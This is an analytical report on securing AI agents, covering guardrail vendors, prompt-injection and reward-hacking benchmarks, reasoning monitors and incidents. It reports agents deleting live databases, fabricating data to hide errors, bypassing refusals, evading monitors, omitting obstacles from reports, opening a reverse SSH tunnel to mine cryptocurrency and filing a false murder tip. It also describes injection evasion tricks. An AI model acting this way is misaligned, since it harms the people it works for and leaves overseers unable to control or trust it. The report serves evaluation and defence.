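If 30 attacks out of 10,000 succeed, the failure rate is only 0.3%, but an attacker who finds one of those 30 can use it repeatedly. A good score doesn't show whether the model resisted the attacks or a classifier stopped them first. To find out, the shop would have to run the test with and without the classifier. That comparison would be useful when the shop changes its model, because it would show how much of the old score came from the model's training.

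F5 and Check Point each sell both the attack test and the classifier. If a vendor trains its classifier on the attacks it uses in the test, the agent will probably do better on the test than against a new attacker.

### The buyers and what they bought

Until 2025, most companies specializing in AI security were independent. Larger companies have since bought many of them, and have also bought bigger cloud and identity security firms.

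| Buyer | Acquired company | Completed | Price | What customers can buy now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Wiz | 11 March 2026 | $32 billion | Wiz, under its own name within Google Cloud |
| Palo Alto Networks | CyberArk | 11 February 2026 | $25 billion | CyberArk's products separately, with integration under way |
| Check Point | Lakera | Fourth quarter of 2025 | About $190 million in net cash | Check Point AI Red Teaming and Check Point AI Agent Security |
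| F5 | CalypsoAI | September 2025 | $180 million | F5 AI Guardrails and F5 AI Red Team |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | Late 2025 | $260 million, according to press reports | Falcon Guardian |

The prices vary in reliability. Google (2026) confirmed the closing date of the Wiz deal but gave no price. The $32 billion figure comes from *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026), a notice from Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that advised Google. Palo Alto Networks published its terms as $45 in cash and 2.2005 of its own shares for each CyberArk share, and the $25 billion total comes from CRN's *Palo Alto Networks Completes $25B Acquisition Of CyberArk For Identity Security Push*.

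The $300 million price in Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* is an estimate, and Check Point later reported the lower figure in the table. The two figures may not be comparable, because net cash excludes the money Lakera already held and any payment in shares. The CalypsoAI price comes from Help Net Security's *F5 moves to secure generative AI with CalypsoAI acquisition*, and the date comes from F5's *Blog posts on APIs in AI models*. CrowdStrike disclosed no terms when it announced the Pangea deal. CRN's *CrowdStrike To Expand AI Security Portfolio With Deal To Acquire Pangea* (2025) attributes the $260 million price to The Wall Street Journal.

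The buyers gave similar reasons for their deals. Check Point and CrowdStrike both announced theirs on 16 September 2025. Check Point promised an "end-to-end AI security stack", and CrowdStrike (2025) promised the "first complete" product for AI detection and response. Palo Alto Networks wanted to protect human, machine and agent identities together. Google wanted a single security platform that works across its own cloud and rival clouds.

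The smaller companies' products soon took their buyers' names. Wormke's *F5 completes acquisition of CalypsoAI* also introduced the two renamed F5 products. CrowdStrike's *AIDR general availability* (2025) came three months after the Pangea announcement, and its *Secure AI agents at runtime* now presents Falcon Guardian as its flagship product of this kind. CrowdStrike has since bought SGNL for identity and Seraphic for security.

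Customers may benefit from having one supplier, because an investigator can follow an incident from start to finish if the same company records the prompt, the program that ran and the account it used. But a mistaken assumption at that company could weaken several layers of security at once. Google is unusual in selling AI models, the cloud on which agents run and now Wiz, a tool for finding faults in both. Customers have reason to check that Wiz is as strict with Google's services as with competing ones.

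### What vendors mean by alignment

Vendors use "alignment" in several senses. On its product page for Falcon Guardian, CrowdStrike says security teams need to connect prompts with actions "to identify agentic misalignment", which seems to mean a gap between what the user asked for and what the agent did. F5 writes about aligning a model's outputs with regulations such as Europe's data protection law. A model that never reveals personal data could be aligned in F5's sense and still mislead a customer about a refund.

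CrowdStrike's sense of the term is closer to that of alignment researchers, but its documentation describes a product with limited means of finding gaps between what an agent was asked to do and what it did. Comparing the two requires the steps in between, which the default endpoint setting leaves out. The Claude Code hooks include tool calls but not the model's reasoning. The sensor could still show that an agent told to fix a test had uploaded a file. It would provide less evidence about whether the agent had misunderstood the task, followed an injected instruction or pursued an aim of its own. A security team can contain all three in the same way, but only the model's developer can correct the last one by retraining.

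Most of these products treat the model as untrusted, however well its developer trained it. Palo Alto Networks calls its scanning "model-agnostic", meaning it works with any model. CrowdStrike justifies this approach with the example of a state-backed attacker who used prompts to bypass a leading model's safeguards, then used the model to automate attacks around the world. AWS gave a similar reason for its choice of policy language, as described earlier.

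Customers may rely on the model's training more than the marketing suggests. CrowdStrike advises them to start with policies that only monitor and report. In that mode, the classifier can detect the hidden instruction in the shop's support ticket, record it and still let it through. Unless the shop has another control, only the model's own resistance to the instruction then prevents the agent from sending the order history. Starting this way is sensible, because a new classifier may block a lot of legitimate work. But if a company never moves beyond monitoring, the product only records attacks, and the company still depends on the model's developer to prevent them.

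### When the classifier is wrong

A classifier that guards an agent is also a model, and an attacker can search for text that fools it. CrowdStrike's release notes, *Model updates* (2026), describe an early March update that improved detection of attacks that used emojis, invisible characters, or slashes and dashes to break up a suspicious phrase. They also report fewer false alarms on harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore". A developer who told an agent to ignore blank lines could plausibly have triggered the old version.

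The vendors' main reply is that their classifiers keep improving. Later in March, CrowdStrike switched to an ensemble, which combines the verdicts of several models (Lapine, 2026, *Model updates*). Check Point says that Lakera's defences adapt as Gandalf's players find new attacks. Both approaches should help, but an ensemble is much stronger than a single model only if its models miss different attacks. Dung and Mai made the same point about layers of protection in general.

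CrowdStrike's customers get improvements automatically, but an update can also make text that passed one day fail the next. An auditor who reruns an old decision may then get a different answer. Kaptein and colleagues wanted to avoid this problem by requiring deterministic policies.

Check Point claims that Lakera detects more than 98% of attacks and raises false alarms on less than 0.5% of harmless text. CrowdStrike claims 99% "detection efficacy", citing internal tests in a footnote.

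Even a classifier that achieved Check Point's figures could be hard to use. Suppose the shop's agents read a million pieces of text a month and 100 of them contain an attack. With a 98% detection rate and a 0.5% false alarm rate, the classifier catches 98 attacks, misses two, and flags about 5,000 harmless texts, so only about one alert in 52 is real. If the shop blocks everything the classifier flags, thousands of ordinary tickets and documents never reach the agents. If staff review the alerts first, they must read about 170 a day and may stop paying attention.

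Vendors combine classifiers with other controls. CrowdStrike's detectors include lists of known malicious addresses and text patterns that customers define, both of which give predictable results. Many of the same companies also sell limits on identity or network access. These limits can stop the agent from emailing the order history even if the classifier misses the hidden instruction, but they don't stop it from misusing an action it is allowed to take.

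## What controlled tests show about each layer

Controlled tests change one part of a system and keep the rest the same, so they can separate a classifier's contribution from the model's. But most detailed results come from companies that build the models or from firms that sell testing to those companies.

### Resistance to hostile text

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes two tests of prompt injection. In OpenAI's own test, an automated attacker hides instructions in outside material that the agent reads. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. The other test, run by Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company, used 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attack succeeded against GPT-6 Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6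 Sol.

The two results are closer than they look, because one counts single attempts and the other counts series of 15. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between the attacks. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker, so they may do better against that kind of attack than against attacks that people devise. For a shop whose customer service agent reads tickets from strangers, 8.5% is the more useful figure, since a stranger can send 15 tickets. Gray Swan tested a version of the model with safeguards switched on, though, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

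Models in the same family can differ a lot in how well they resist indirect injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's result for GPT-6 Sol. If OpenAI used the same attacks to test GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, Sol let through nearly 14 times as many as Astra.

The setting an agent works in can matter more than the model. In February 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.6, which it has since replaced. According to VentureBeat, all attacks on the model in a restricted coding environment failed, even with 200 attempts. When the agent operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on a single attempt and 78.6% succeeded within 200. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. Some scenarios must therefore have been easy to attack and others very hard, so an average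 across them doesn't show which ones a company should worry about most.

The clearest comparisons for Google's models come from outside testers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's prompt injection tests. At the other extreme, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The security firm PromptArmor claims that its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a reason to advertise a difficult test, but if the claim is right, perfect scores elsewhere partly reflect weak attacks.

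### Cheating when nobody attacks

An agent can also cause harm when everything it reads is harmless. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes a benchmark for reward hacking. Agents work through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one example, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

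| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A company can use the table more reliably to rule models out than to choose among the best ones. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. Chance could therefore explain part of the gap between 4.1% and 8.0%, but it can't plausibly explain the gap between 8.0% and 50.9%. The developer's name is also a poor guide, since Google built both the third model in the table and the last.

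Outside rules would have to be very effective to make up for a poor choice of model. They would have to stop almost 99% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating to bring it down to GPT-6.2 Astra's rate. If they stopped 80%, about 12.6% of runs would still involve cheating, which is more than Gemini 4 Neon's rate with no added rules. Some of this cheating would also be hard for a rule to catch. The agent in the build-file example had permission to delete files, so a rule could have stopped it only if the system recorded which files were in use.

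Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, a possible conflict of interest when an OpenAI model ranks first. But Gray Swan publishes its results by model and by environment, and models rank differently in its prompt injection tests.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on small tasks is a warning about important ones. That seems plausible, but it isn't safe to infer that a model which rarely cheats on ordinary tasks will behave well everywhere. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents faced extremely difficult hacking challenges and could cheat by attacking the test equipment instead. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the equipment in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the UK AI Security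 Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in a different test, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both tests ran without the classifiers that would normally block hacking, and the institute simulated every action in its test.

These results are compatible because the temptations were different. OpenAI acknowledges that its test covers only two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks. A company should therefore test a model on temptations its own agents will face, such as a failing test the agent could delete or a refund it could approve to close a ticket faster.

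Even a well-chosen test may undercount. The AI Security Institute used a language model to check each run of its own evaluations for cheating, and it treats the results as minimum estimates because that model may miss some cases. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra did.

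### What classifiers catch and what they cost

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos allow an unusually clean test of guarding classifiers because they are the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to anyone and has extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

Any difference between their scores should therefore come from the safeguards. paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that in the previous version, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test in which agents complete tasks by typing commands. The hacking safeguards caused the loss even though the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. On similar work, an operator would complete about five fewer tasks in every hundred.

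The safeguards use a classifier that sends some requests to a fallback model. According to paddo, every attack that succeeded in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback, which was easier to break than the main model. An operator who tests only the main model would miss this weakness.

The earlier results for Claude Opus 4.6 also compare the model with and without safeguards. When the agent operated a graphical screen, safeguards reduced the attackers' success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, about a quarter. The safeguards helped, but an operator could hardly rely on them against a persistent attacker.

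Anthropic also reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission requests by 84% in its own use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Fewer requests save users' attention and may help prevent harm if people read the remaining ones more carefully, but the 84% figure does not measure harm prevented.

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier, instead of the user, decides whether most actions may go ahead. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had done more than the user wanted. Because these cases came from real work, the 17% is close to the measurement a company needs, but with only 52 cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

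Auto mode became the default in August. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attacks succeeded. If the runs were independent, this suggests a success rate below roughly 0.4% for attacks like those in the test. Defences generally do much worse once attackers adapt to them. For example, a researcher's targeted attack on auto mode succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts.

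### Rules that don't depend on a model's judgement

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has been the standard way to test defences against prompt injection. It simulates an office workspace, a team chat, a bank and a travel agency. An agent receives one of 97 tasks, such as paying a bill, and uses tools to complete it. Each of the 629 security tests places an attacker's instruction in something the agent will read, such as the bill itself.

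AgentDojo records whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker got what they wanted. Ordinary code checks both by examining the result, for example whether money reached the attacker's account. Both scores matter because an agent that refused to do anything would stop every attack but finish none of the user's tasks.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used the benchmark to test CaMeL, a system that separates instructions the agent can trust from data it can't. Suppose an employee asks an agent to find a supplier's latest invoice and send the total to the finance team. One model reads only this request and writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the total and emails it to finance. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the total. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction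 to send out the customer list, the agent doesn't send it, because the program has no such step and the second model can't add one.

CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from. Before every tool call, ordinary software checks a policy that might, for example, forbid sending confidential data to an address found in an outsider's email. With these protections, the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL's guarantee covers which actions the agent takes, not whether the data is true. If the supplier's invoice contains a false total, CaMeL will still send it to finance.

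*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a 2026 successor by Foerster and colleagues, shows that the amount of performance lost depends on the kind of work. It applied the idea to agents that operate a graphical screen. These agents normally look at the screen before deciding where to click, so writing the whole plan in advance is much harder. The design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also arrange a page so that the agent followed the wrong branch of its own plan. The plan would still allow every step, and policies on paths have the same weakness.

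A simpler rule can be cheaper but leave larger gaps. Dang's *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show* describes a test in which researchers told five leading models to cheat. One fixed policy, applied when an agent called a tool, reduced successful cheats by about 79%. Cogent, Dang's employer, published the result on its blog and argued in the headline that security has to be enforced outside the model. The result partly supports that argument, because the policy stopped most cheats by models that were deliberately trying. The remaining fifth still succeeded, presumably by routes the policy didn't cover.

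A narrower boundary can do better. In *Prompt Injection Evals*, Mikhalev (2026) tested six models behind the same boundary and reported that no data left the company. Outside controls handle this kind of goal well because they can keep data in by blocking network routes. A rule against cheating is much harder to enforce this way.

Boundaries also have to withstand attacks by the agent itself. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help, but their safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026; Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

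### What agents do after a refusal

Tests of rules usually measure whether the rule stopped the first bad action. But a live agent keeps working after a rule blocks an action, and its next step depends on the model.

OpenAI tested this with Auto-review, a feature of its coding agent in which a second model judges commands that would run outside the sandbox. Each test began just after the reviewer had refused a request. The agent could stop or look for a safer method, but it failed the test if it tried much the same thing again or bypassed the reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra did not fail in any run.

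Both models did worse when the barrier came from the environment, such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and outside controls would probably have stopped many of the attempts. Still, the same refusal is more effective when the model accepts it. A company that switches to a more persistent model may find gaps in its rules that the old model hadn't exposed.

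The company also needs to know when the agent meets a barrier. In the comparison that Mowshowitz summarises, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. An operator shouldn't depend on the agent's own account when the gateway's log records each refusal.

Refusals are less effective when agents can read about each other's attempts. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). The agents worked on tasks with automatic tests and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

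When Vaid changed only the cheat's label, most agents still copied it when it was marked as rejected, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected it. On a different problem with an empty record, cheating recurred in 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

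Vaid found that agents which rarely cheat alone cheat most of the time after seeing a teammate do it, so a low score on a benchmark for single agents may not hold for a team. Stopping agents from reading each other's rejected attempts may be a simple control, though a company still needs to keep those attempts in its audit log.

### What only the developer can change

Some outside controls scan the model's written reasoning. A monitor might detect a plan to delete a failing test before the agent acts on it. This works only if the reasoning reflects what the model will do, and that depends on training.

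Training can also damage this link. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training. It often wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat, so a second model could catch it by reading that reasoning. The researchers then added a training penalty for reasoning that revealed such plans. The model eventually learned to hide its intent but still cheated often, so anyone who judged it by its reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

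Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid putting strong training pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning. A company that buys the finished model can't make that choice or reverse it. It can install a better monitor, but the monitor can't find a plan the model no longer writes down. The company can still check the model's actions and their results, such as whether the failing test still exists.

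OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, a model it has released, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded in evading monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the model's reasoning, so part of the drop could reflect what the model writes rather than what it does. Astra also did better on other tests that measured actions, including the Auto-review test, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

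### Changing the model and the controls together

To find out whether a better model can make up for missing rules, or the reverse, researchers have to test several models with and without the same rules. A test that changes only the model or only the rules can't show how much a company would gain from changing the other.

OpenAI's system card contains the closest thing to such a test. Four models worked in realistic workplace applications, such as email and project management, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Each model did the tasks with and without a "confirmation policy", a set of instructions on when to stop and ask for the user's approval.

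| Model | Bad outcomes without the policy | Bad outcomes with the policy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 12% |

The policy more than halved bad outcomes for the three older models but hardly changed them for GPT-6 Astra. If it had removed 57% of Astra's bad outcomes too, the rate would have fallen to about 1.5%. Astra's training had apparently already removed most of the errors the policy could prevent. OpenAI trains Astra to be careful with important actions and to follow the policy, so some overlap is unsurprising.

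How much the benefits of the policy and the better model overlap depends on the type of harm. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases. Adding the policy reduced this to 7.4%, and switching to Astra without the policy reduced it to 6.8%, so either change alone had nearly the same effect. For data leaks, the policy reduced Sol's rate only from 14.1% to 8.8%. Astra leaked data in 4.3% of cases without the policy and 4.5% with it, so switching models reduced leaks more than adding the policy did. A likely reason is that a model can easily recognise that it should ask before making a transaction, but it may leak data during a step that looks routine.

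The confirmation policy in this test is an instruction that works only if the model obeys it, so the test doesn't settle the question for runtime governance. Anthropic similarly found that safety instructions improved how its September model handled harmful requests on claude.ai. A gateway that enforced the policy would probably have prevented more unauthorised purchases, since even Astra made them in 4.3% of cases with the instruction in place. The test also measured bad outcomes but not finished tasks, so we can't tell how often the policy made the agents stop and ask unnecessarily.

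Dang and Mikhalev each applied one outside control to several models. But Dang told every model to cheat, which removes much of the difference that alignment training would normally make. Mikhalev's result was the same for all six models, so we can't tell from it whether a better-aligned model would have added anything. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) compared 14 models, isolating one variable at a time. This method measures each variable's effect well but is poorly suited to finding out whether two of them overlap.

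No published study seems to have tested models of clearly different alignment on the same ordinary work, with and without an enforced policy, and counted both harm and completed tasks. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by giving the same customer service work to GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are far apart in Gray Swan's cheating test. Each model would do the work once with broad permissions and once behind a gateway that caps refunds, limits outside email and requires approval for deletions. Human reviewers would judge a random sample of the finished tasks without knowing which model or controls were used.

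If the gateway stopped most of Flash's errors but few of Astra's, the two layers would overlap, and a company with a good model would gain little from those rules. The researchers would also have to repeat the test with an attacker who could adapt to each combination.

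## What incident reports show

Incidents are unplanned tests of models and controls together on live systems. Each report describes a single incident involving one model with one set of permissions, and its author usually has something to defend or sell. The most useful cases are those where two parties agree on what happened but dispute who was to blame.

### PocketOS and Railway

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The next day PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

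The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When its login details didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses, and says he did not know it could also delete volumes. A single request deleted the live volume in nine seconds.

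When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. It also quoted one of its standing rules, which forbade destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Crane calls this a written confession, but it is weaker evidence than that suggests, because a model asked to explain itself writes something plausible, which may not be how it came to act. The rule it quoted was also about git, a tool for tracking changes to code, not a hosting company's storage. A careful employee would see that the reason for the rule applies equally to a database, but software that enforced the rule as written would have let the request through.

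Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches Crane's on the main events. The request carried a valid token, so Railway's API carried it out as it would have for a script. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately.

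The two accounts differ on how much choice Crane had. He writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token, so every token was "effectively root", meaning unrestricted. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

They also differ on the backups. Crane believed the backups had been deleted with the volume, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The most recent copy he could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April message announcing the recovery and describes it as apparently complete.

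Crane was therefore wrong that the loss was permanent, though his belief was reasonable at the time. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Drivers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their records from payment histories and calendars.

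Later accounts have added errors. Crane dates the deletion to Friday 24 April, while Claw Times (2026) gives 25 April. Claw Times also says recovery took 30 hours, which is roughly how long Crane had waited without an answer when he wrote his post. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery.

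Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and now delays the deletion of backups too. Abdelwahab concludes that "this issue can't happen moving forward", but that is right only if somebody notices within two days that the volume is gone. PocketOS lost its volume on a Friday afternoon, and a company that closes for the weekend might not notice until Monday, after the delay had run out. The delay also doesn't help if an agent overwrites records without deleting the volume.

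Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so the only repairs on record are to the storage service, not to the agent that made the guess. A similar mistake followed within about three months. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, a newer model, mistook a live database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. Newer training hadn't eliminated this mistake, though one case can't show whether Opus 5 makes it less often than its predecessor.

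### Replit and Kiro

The best-known earlier case dates from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using Replit's coding agent. According to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), the agent ignored explicit instructions not to alter code, deleted a live database and made up data to hide the error. *It took 9 seconds* (2026), from the newsletter AI Eng Simplified, adds that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze".

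The model's behaviour was worse here than at PocketOS, since it disobeyed a clear instruction and then hid what it had done. But the freeze was only an instruction, so the database still accepted the agent's commands. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced in response that the company would automatically separate development and live databases.

The dispute over Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, is harder to settle because the two sides give very different accounts of the event. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. According to that report, AWS engineers let Kiro make some changes to a live system in December 2025. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour outage followed, mainly affecting China. Several Amazon employees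 told the newspaper that this was at least the second disruption in recent months involving the company's AI tools.

Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, which gave the engineer more access than intended, and that this could happen with any developer tool. It said the interruption was brief, affected only the service customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries. It called the claim of a second event "entirely false". Amazon also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

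Much of the two accounts is compatible. An outage can last 13 hours and still be small if it affects only a cost-tracking tool in one region. Amazon called Kiro's involvement a "coincidence" but didn't deny it. Its statement doesn't mention the decision to delete the environment, which is the part that concerns the model. The accounts directly contradict each other only on the second event, where anonymous employees disagree with Amazon, which sells Kiro.

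Amazon's explanation also leaves unclear whether Kiro asked for approval before the deletion. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action", but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Those permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but approval is a separate control. The public accounts are consistent with the engineer approving the deletion, in which case a person made the final mistake, or with somebody having switched off the approval request, in which case the agent made the decision alone.

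Peer review is a sensible fix in both cases, because a second engineer might have questioned the broad role or the deletion. It will also give engineers more work, since Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro.

### ROME and the cloud firewall

The researchers who trained the agent, ROME, describe the cryptocurrency case rather differently from Gupta, who used it to argue for "platform engineering 2.0". *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that they were called to an urgent meeting early one morning after Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from their training servers. The violations included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining.

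The researchers first suspected a network misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training logs and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. None of the tasks included instructions to generate this traffic, and none required it.

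In the most striking instance, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. A reverse tunnel is an encrypted connection that starts inside a network and lets someone outside send commands back through it. Firewall rules that block incoming connections don't stop it because the connection is outgoing. The agent also diverted some of the training hardware to mining cryptocurrency.

The infrastructure mainly served as an alarm, although Gupta credits it with providing the control. The agent set up the tunnel and used it, and the violations recurred over several runs, so at least some outgoing traffic was getting through. The firewall's alerts also could not identify the agent as the source, so the team needed its own training logs to do that.

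The researchers tried to fix the problem in the model itself. They built practice tasks with hidden tempting shortcuts, such as changing a protected system file during a coding job, and paired them with example solutions that avoid the shortcuts, for use in further training. Their account of the incident gives no rate for the behaviour before or after, so it doesn't show how well this worked.

The researchers describe the tunnelling and mining as "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. This is an interpretation, because an agent in training tries many actions and the researchers don't show that mining or the tunnel ever helped it score better. Still, the behaviour appeared before any customer could have set a permission, and a vendor's retelling that ends with the firewall omits the part that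 most concerns alignment.

### Harm through permitted access

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model did harm with access it was meant to have, whereas in the cases so far the agent had access that somebody would have removed if they had thought about it. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One Philadelphia police page covered an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, posing as a witness who recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area.

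Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Anthropic says the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The model evidently didn't treat a false witness statement as destructive, though one could argue that it is.

A rule outside the model could have blocked all form submissions, but it would also have blocked searches, newsletter sign-ups and most of the other things people do on web pages, which the model was there to practise. A list of forbidden sites would have worked only if somebody had thought to include police forces. The submission was harmful because its content was false, and neither rule checks for that. A model unwilling to invent evidence in a murder case would not have made the submission, even without a rule.

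The police system marked the tip as spam and never passed it to detectives. The police didn't explain why, so it is unclear whether the filter would catch a similar tip. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable and said the company must strengthen its safeguards.

More detailed instructions might have prevented the false tip, but they aren't a reliable remedy. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) lists two other incidents that Anthropic disclosed at the same time. In one, an agent submitted a federal form after being told not to. In the other, an agent exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying.

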